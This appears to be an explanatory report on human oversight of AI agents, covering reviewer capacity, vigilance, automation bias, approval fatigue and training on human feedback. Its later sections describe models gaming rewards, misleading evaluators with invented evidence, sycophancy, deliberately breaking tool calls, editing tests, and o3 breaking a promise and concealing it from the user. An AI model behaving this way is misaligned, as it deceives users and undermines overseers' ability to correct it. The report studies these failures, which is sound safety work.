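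*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objected that this step requires people to watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees. The safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, who could approve it or how quickly anyone could intervene. The reviewers doubted that the company's capacity for review would grow along with the amount of work AI produced.

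DeepMind had raised several of these doubts itself. It acknowledged that companies might trust AI more than people or save money by watching it less, and that AI works faster and on a larger scale, but it expected its argument to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues think a company should resolve such doubts before relying on this kind of argument to decide whether to use a model, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on its argument in this way. They did not measure how much review took place at DeepMind, so their objection shows a gap in the argument but does not show that oversight failed. The gap looks serious given the figures from the company with 802 developers, where human review fell behind within a year.

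Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary oversight is enough even for people. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Both changes passed through the normal process without anyone having to hide anything.

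### Checking only some of the work

When reviewers don't have time to check every change, they can review the ones that could do the most damage and let the rest through. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes need no human approval and keep track of which code people no longer review. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a quarter, ten of them dangerous, and its reviewers have time for 1,000. They can expect to see one of the ten if they choose at random, but eight if a good ranking puts eight among the 1,000 they review.

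The other two take effect without human review, so safety depends on how accurately the ranking identifies dangerous changes. CrowdStrike's faulty update changed a configuration file, which can easily look less risky than a change to the program. The research agent's note that removing duplicates was unnecessary would probably also have ranked low, because it was a single line about a routine step.

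Random checks do not need a ranking, and they work well for common faults. The formula that gave 12 million checks for 250 planted documents in a billion gives far smaller numbers for them. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the first three rows of the table below, and the same formula gives the other two.

| Share of the work with the fault | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
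|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

These numbers assume that the person checking recognises the fault every time. The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the total amount of work, so a company can monitor a very large operation for widespread problems with a few dozen careful reviews.

Sampling can be especially useful with a learning system, because one bad lesson may cause the same mistake many times. Once the research agent had saved its note, it would have skipped duplicate removal in every later job. A supervisor who checked a few of those jobs thoroughly could have noticed the mistake, traced it to the note and prevented further repeats by deleting the note, without reading the whole memory file.

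Sampling offers almost no protection against a mistake that causes serious harm the first time it happens. If one of 10,000 changes would cause a disaster and reviewers pick 500 at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing it. Even then, they can prevent the disaster only by checking that change before it takes effect. A company can use samples to learn how good its ordinary work is, but it needs some other protection for actions it cannot undo.

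### Auditing what people understand

A company could also check the supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which people explain their research to independent auditors without help from AI. The audits need not cover every change. An auditor might choose a finished experiment or a new training method that took hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

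The auditors prepare in secret and then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to catch up. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, they ask how the work was designed, how the software behaves, why the team made its decisions and how it arrived at its results. At least one person has to be able to answer each important question. The auditors also look for evidence that someone understood the work when the team approved it, not just on the day of the audit. A failed audit delays the release of anything that depends on the work, and after repeated failures the company must withdraw earlier releases.

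The effect could extend to work the auditors don't choose. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked a machine's advice more carefully. If any project might be audited, people have a reason to understand every project.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if one project in ten would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from staff, or roughly 52 hours per audit, not counting preparation to get the auditors started. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding a failure that affects only one project in a hundred would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. For rarer failures, they expect auditors to rely on warning signs, such as a fall in the time people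 spend inspecting what their agents produce.

They also acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and that competition could lead companies to weaken the standard. They would prefer that regulators require audits by outsiders the company does not choose.

A team can pass the audit and still be wrong, because the proposed grading rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension, although the auditors should point them out. A supervisor who had never asked about the research agent's sample might well fail, while one who knew that it contained almost no duplicates could pass despite still believing that the result applied everywhere. The audit can show that a person was in a position to judge the work, which an approval does not show, but it cannot show that the judgement was right.

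Finally, people can slow the work down to a pace they can review. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, describes an open-source project called Pi that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors, and sometimes temporarily stops accepting any. This keeps coverage from falling but considerably reduces output. If the company with 802 developers had kept each reviewer's load at its early 2025 level, it could have handled 1.5 times as many pull requests as before instead of 3.1 times, losing about half of its output.

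## Why people approve what they should refuse

By slowing its agents down or choosing well what to check, a company can make sure a person sees an item that should be refused. The person may still approve it, as the research agent's supervisor did with the report on duplicate removal. Psychologists have studied such mistakes since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in pilots, control-room staff and doctors. Much of what they learned applies to people who supervise AI agents.

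### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that meant German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his laboratory experiment, observers watched a pointer on a clock-like dial and reported when it occasionally took a double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research. Many later experiments found the same decline, now called the vigilance decrement.

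*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the most influential paper on people who supervise automatic machinery, concluded from this work that nobody can attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. It argued that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible" and has to be done by an alarm. The experiments support a weaker claim. In three sets of results reproduced in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), observers still detected between about half and three quarters of the signals at the end of a long session. Such an observer is useful against a recurring fault but has a good chance of missing one that happens only once.

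Rare signals are also harder to catch than common ones. One explanation is that observers learn how rare the signals are and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Some experiments suggest that people also become less able to tell a signal from its background, and others that they stop looking. Psychologists still disagree about how much each contributes. The first explanation should worry anyone who relies on human approval, because it makes careless approval fairly reasonable. A reviewer whose last 500 approvals all turned out well has good evidence that the next request is safe too.

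Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention did nothing. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it. These results support short shifts and rotation between tasks. They apply less directly to AI agents, because laboratory signals disappear quickly, whereas a request for permission stays on the screen until somebody answers it. The agent's supervisor is unlikely to miss the request but may not take in its content.

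### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events in a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

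On six other occasions the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted. The students knew the instruments were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong. On average they followed the aid 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter of them followed it every time.

The students thought the aid detected about 81% of events, when it detected 94%, so excessive faith in the machine does not explain this. People can doubt a machine and still do what it recommends. The aid also improved the students' overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. A manager who looked only at the overall score would rightly conclude that the aid helped, but might never notice that it had introduced a new kind of mistake.

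Doctors make such mistakes too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts but not how often this would happen at work.

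Experience may protect people better in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers gave that rating just as often with the false alarms as without them. Each group contributed only 30 such readings in each condition.

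Skitka concluded that the errors were unique to automated settings, but her experiment compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had no advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If that result is typical, the danger comes from receiving a ready-made answer, and a summary from a trusted colleague could mislead a supervisor just as badly.

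The obvious remedies did poorly. In a second experiment, Skitka tried adding another crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation, and telling people that they must verify every one. None of these reduced errors. Explaining the typical errors and how to avoid them cut wrong compliance from 3.84 cases out of six to 2.59, but people missed as many unannounced events as before. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training about AI. Erroneous advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

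Independent information is a more promising remedy, but how people receive it matters. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable instruments on the same screen as the aid and often ignored them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Forming a separate view also takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

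Sánchez suggests that AI advice helps most when a person can check it easily. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But checking a diagnosis in fluent prose can take as much reasoning as making one. When 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, though the model alone scored 92%.

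Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis, since neither trial tested it, but it suggests a practical change to how the research agent's results are reported. The agent's claim that accuracy had not fallen was hard to judge from the report. If the company's software had automatically printed the number of duplicates in the sample beside the result, the supervisor could have seen the problem at a glance.

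### Taking over at the worst moment

To step in at the right time, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on around a system. This takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has not had time to do this.

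Bainbridge's "ironies" arise when designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including emergencies. The automatic controls may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control. When operators finally have to act, they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

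Monitoring has a similar flaw. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check in real time whether those decisions are right. The operator can only decide whether they seem acceptable, and has no sound basis for that either if the company uses the computer because human judgement is not good enough. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task".

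A fatal crash in 2018 shows how these problems can combine. On the evening of March 18, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the human operator to intervene.

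The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automatic system in control. On the evening of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

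The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. It described long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which gets worse the more rarely a system fails. Uber had banned phone use in its cars and had cameras pointed at its operators, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. Even its infrequent checks over about ten months had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

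About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars. After the crash, it restored the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB judged that these changes begin to address the problem. Skitka's finding that a second crew member made no difference may not apply to Uber's second operator, who takes over other duties so that the driver can concentrate on the road. Her co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they watched the same screen as the pilot.

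After the crash, Uber also stopped switching off the car's original emergency brakes during automatic driving, and the evidence for this change is stronger. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, those brakes prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. They did not depend on anyone watching the road. Bainbridge had recommended automatic responses for failures that develop within seconds. She thought engineers should not build a system if they could not provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

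### A dangerous command among routine requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. A developer might answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. People who face so many requests tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. If one in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

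To find out whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The classifier did equally well throughout.

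Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either one could have stopped a command alone, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. They refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have mattered most.

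Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. The classifier was about to replace permission requests as the default for many customers, and the company also promotes it as a way to get more work done. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and developers probably take more care with their own code. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, because testers who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner.

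A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this study, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Its record looks less impressive on real mistakes, because it missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, which shows that people do sometimes catch dangerous actions in their own work.

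Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use, among sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users could choose how to work, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of this gap. Still, the experiment's gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these doubts are unlikely to reverse the result for routine requests. For high-stakes changes to systems in use, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

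Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, and a plan offers more to object to than a single command. But the contrast with single commands suggests that people review rare, consequential requests more carefully.

Vigilance research supports giving people fewer and weightier decisions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. A person who reviews every action sees one dangerous request in every 200. Now suppose a classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions, wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless ones, and sends only what it stops to a person. That person sees about eight requests, and more than half are dangerous. The research suggests that people would be much better at spotting dangerous requests under these conditions. But about one dangerous action in nine would get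 past the classifier without a person seeing it.

Reviewing an agent's plan can mislead people too, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. A plan can also leave out something important, as the research agent's plan for its second job did.

### Losing the skill to judge

Rest can restore a reviewer's attention, but lost skill takes longer to recover. Bainbridge described experienced plant operators who could bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades when people do not use it. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by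 hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

The best direct evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 22.4% in the three months after.

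Because this was an observational study, the cause could be something else, such as a change in the patients or the season. The study was also too short to show whether the loss lasts. And doctors with AI may still do better than doctors who never had it. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. For patients, that benefit may outweigh some loss of unaided skill. But someone supervising an AI system needs that unaided skill to catch the system's mistakes.

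Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into a general argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People who delegate work to agents get fewer chances to practise that judgement, and hours of routine approval dull their attention, so they become less fit to supervise the longer they do it. Beginners may be even worse off, because they may never learn to do the task they are supposed to check.

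The argument is plausible, but some parts of it are better supported than others. Decades of experiments have established that attention declines during a session. The evidence that AI causes lasting damage is newer and includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with language models. Some of this evidence concerns people who let AI do a task for them, and reviewing an agent's work may affect people differently. Mitchell and colleagues respond that the person using an agent is usually also the person supervising it.

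They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. This is a good reason not to count on people adapting, though it does not show that they will fail to.

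The main remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that companies rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. These proposals fit what psychologists know about skill, but they make supervision more expensive just when it seems less necessary. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely practise on real problems.

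### Giving reviewers a reason to refuse

Reviewers also need a reason to use their skills. A few months before the Tempe crash, Uber gave the car's operator a performance reward based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured how well she watched the road. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies reward careful scrutiny, drop output targets that discourage it, and choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. By that standard, a developer with a quota of changes to complete is a poor choice to approve an agent's changes.

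Feeling accountable may help people check more carefully, but that feeling is hard to impose. In a flight simulator study, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automatic systems more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they would be held accountable. Those pilots may simply have been more careful people. Naming someone as responsible for each approval therefore does not guarantee that the person will check.

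A company can measure whether reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in an agent's work, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Ten planted errors can be enough to tell a strong reviewer from a weak one. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has about a 7% chance of missing three or more of the ten, while a reviewer who catches half has about a 95% chance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or more training. Telling reviewers which errors they missed also gives them the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

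Planting errors has drawbacks. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that any measure of performance can become a target. Reviewers might learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at noticing real ones. But without some such test, a company can't tell careful approvals from careless ones, and if it trains its agent on them, the training process will treat both the same way.

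## What a system learns from a supervisor's mistakes

A careless approval lets one bad action through. If a company also trains its agent on that approval, similar actions become more likely in every later job. The condition of correction requires the system to learn what its supervisor meant to teach, but training uses only what the supervisor rewarded. Where the two differ, the system can learn the kinds of bad behavior its supervisor fails to notice.

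### Learning from human feedback

An early failure came in March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations with people on Twitter, where anyone could act as its teacher. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said it had tested Tay with many groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour it had learned.

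Developers now usually collect feedback in a more controlled way, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to establish in 2017. It has three steps:

1. The system produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. This happens thousands of times with different requests.
2. Software trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
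3. The system produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People never see most of the answers in the third step. Their judgement reaches the system only through the reward model, which generalizes from a limited number of their choices to every answer the system might give. This saves people a lot of time. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

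In the same work, the researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This well-known failure is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what that measure was meant to track. The evaluators had chosen honestly between the clips they saw, but their choices did not distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one.

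### When raters share a blind spot

Training can amplify such a mistake. Suppose a company's research agent reports on experiments that cannot settle the question they were meant to answer, and the company trains the agent on people's comparisons of these reports. The agent writes three kinds of report. A candid report states that the experiment was unsuitable, a confident one gives a conclusion the data do not support, and a sloppy one contains an arithmetic mistake that anyone would notice.

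The raters prefer candid reports to sloppy ones 95% of the time. But they prefer confident reports to candid ones 70% of the time, because a clear result looks more useful. A reward model that fits these choices scores a candid report 2.94 points higher than a sloppy one (ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05)), and a confident report 0.85 points higher than a candid one (ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3)).

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the system's original behaviour. The best balance between score and penalty is reached when each report's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(k × score), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. A weaker penalty means a larger k, so k measures how strongly training favours high scores.

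| Kind of report | Before training | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 60% | 56% | 36% | 9% |
| Confident but unsupported | 20% | 43% | 64% | 91% |
| Sloppy | 20% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The share of bad reports rises from 40% to 91%. But a supervisor who counts only the mistakes that raters recognise would see them fall from 20% to almost none and conclude that training had worked very well.

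Hiring more raters with the same preference would not help, because their comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%. Random mistakes do much less damage. If the raters decided a fifth of their comparisons by tossing a coin, they would still choose candid reports over sloppy ones 86% of the time, and the reward model would rank the two correctly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found a similar effect with real people. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages or solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

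Without being asked to, the trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that were harder to read and more likely to pass evaluators' simple tests. People with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but supervisors of busy agents often have less than ten minutes for each decision.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, based only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, this training did not improve the model's explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. The more accurate grader reduced the deception, but a company that judged the two kinds of training by human approval alone could have chosen the worse one.

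### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, user ratings helped cause a similar failure in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it supported their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

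OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

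Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests and gave the new version to a small number of users. The test results were good and the users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and user response over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

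The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped to produce the fault. If a model learns to please the people who rate it, their ratings will make it look better. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent, which made them more valuable than the company realised.

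OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had misjudged the model before releasing it. Restoring the old version limited the damage to a few days but could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

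OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process.

### A coding model retrained every few hours

Some companies retrain on user reactions far more often. Cursor already trained its code-suggestion system this way and now does the same with its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. It releases the new version if the tests show no serious decline.

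In a comparison, the method made users 2.28% more likely to keep the agent's edits and 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. It also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores.

Cursor's Composer model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a penalty. For example, if success adds one point and failure subtracts one, an agent with a 30% chance of success can expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points for trying and zero for a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

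The second trick was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward; otherwise, the share of interactions with edits would have fallen steeply. Training can teach an agent to ask for help as a way to avoid being judged, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that agents will ask at the right moments.

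Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users who need working code will complain. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, gives another reason to value real use. He says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that might earn more reward there.

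The argument works well for faults that users notice. With both of its tricks, Composer did less work, which people and monitoring software can see. A hidden security flaw in code that runs properly would not annoy anyone, and the user might keep the edit, which would count in the edit's favour. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but this condition fails where users cannot judge the work.

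A fault discovered late also does more harm when releases are frequent. OpenAI took about two days to decide that its update had gone wrong. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release nine more versions in that time, each trained partly on reactions to the faulty behaviour.

The quality of supervisors' reactions may also decline. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired supervisors skim an agent's plans and approve them, and the company treats those approvals as successes. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor even less careful. Nobody has yet measured the whole loop, but Wen and colleagues demonstrated one part of it when their model learned to make its errors harder to spot. The approvals could be as poor as those in Anthropic's study, where testers approved 86% of dangerous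 commands.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. They also want companies, before training on approvals, to check them against a separate measure of how well people are supervising.

### Models that side with the grader

In these cases, a system learned particular behaviours that happened to score well. A system could also learn a more general strategy. Its work is scored by a process, usually automated, called a grader, and it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do what they intend.

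In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers kept this information out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test.

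They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
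|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a supervisor who tested it only then would have thought it trustworthy. In one case, the model recalled that OpenAI's leaders regard any broken commitment as a failure, but it predicted that keeping its promise would make the grader's tests fail, and it broke the promise without telling the user. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a much larger difference late in training.

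The researchers then tested harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They used documents in which the grader preferred one style while users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law called for another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties instead, the results changed comparatively little during training, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at following any preference they had read about.

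Training that rewards cheating seems to make models respond more strongly to a grader's supposed preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded them for passing tests, and both learned to edit the tests. In the original gpt-oss-120b, the grader's supposed preference changed the use of one coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15.

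If these results hold more widely, they are a serious problem for the condition of correction. A supervisor who catches a reward-seeking model breaking a promise can penalise it, but Højmark and colleagues point out that the model may learn only that graders check promises in this kind of task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the concern that such systems will try to perform well only in ways that people can check.

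A model's written reasoning does not always show what it is doing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

The evidence has limits, many of which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, not from a model that OpenAI has released. The tasks were mostly short, and on some of the coding tests the trend was weak or uncertain. The method also had trouble with one of three models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. That model was supposed to favour users but slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

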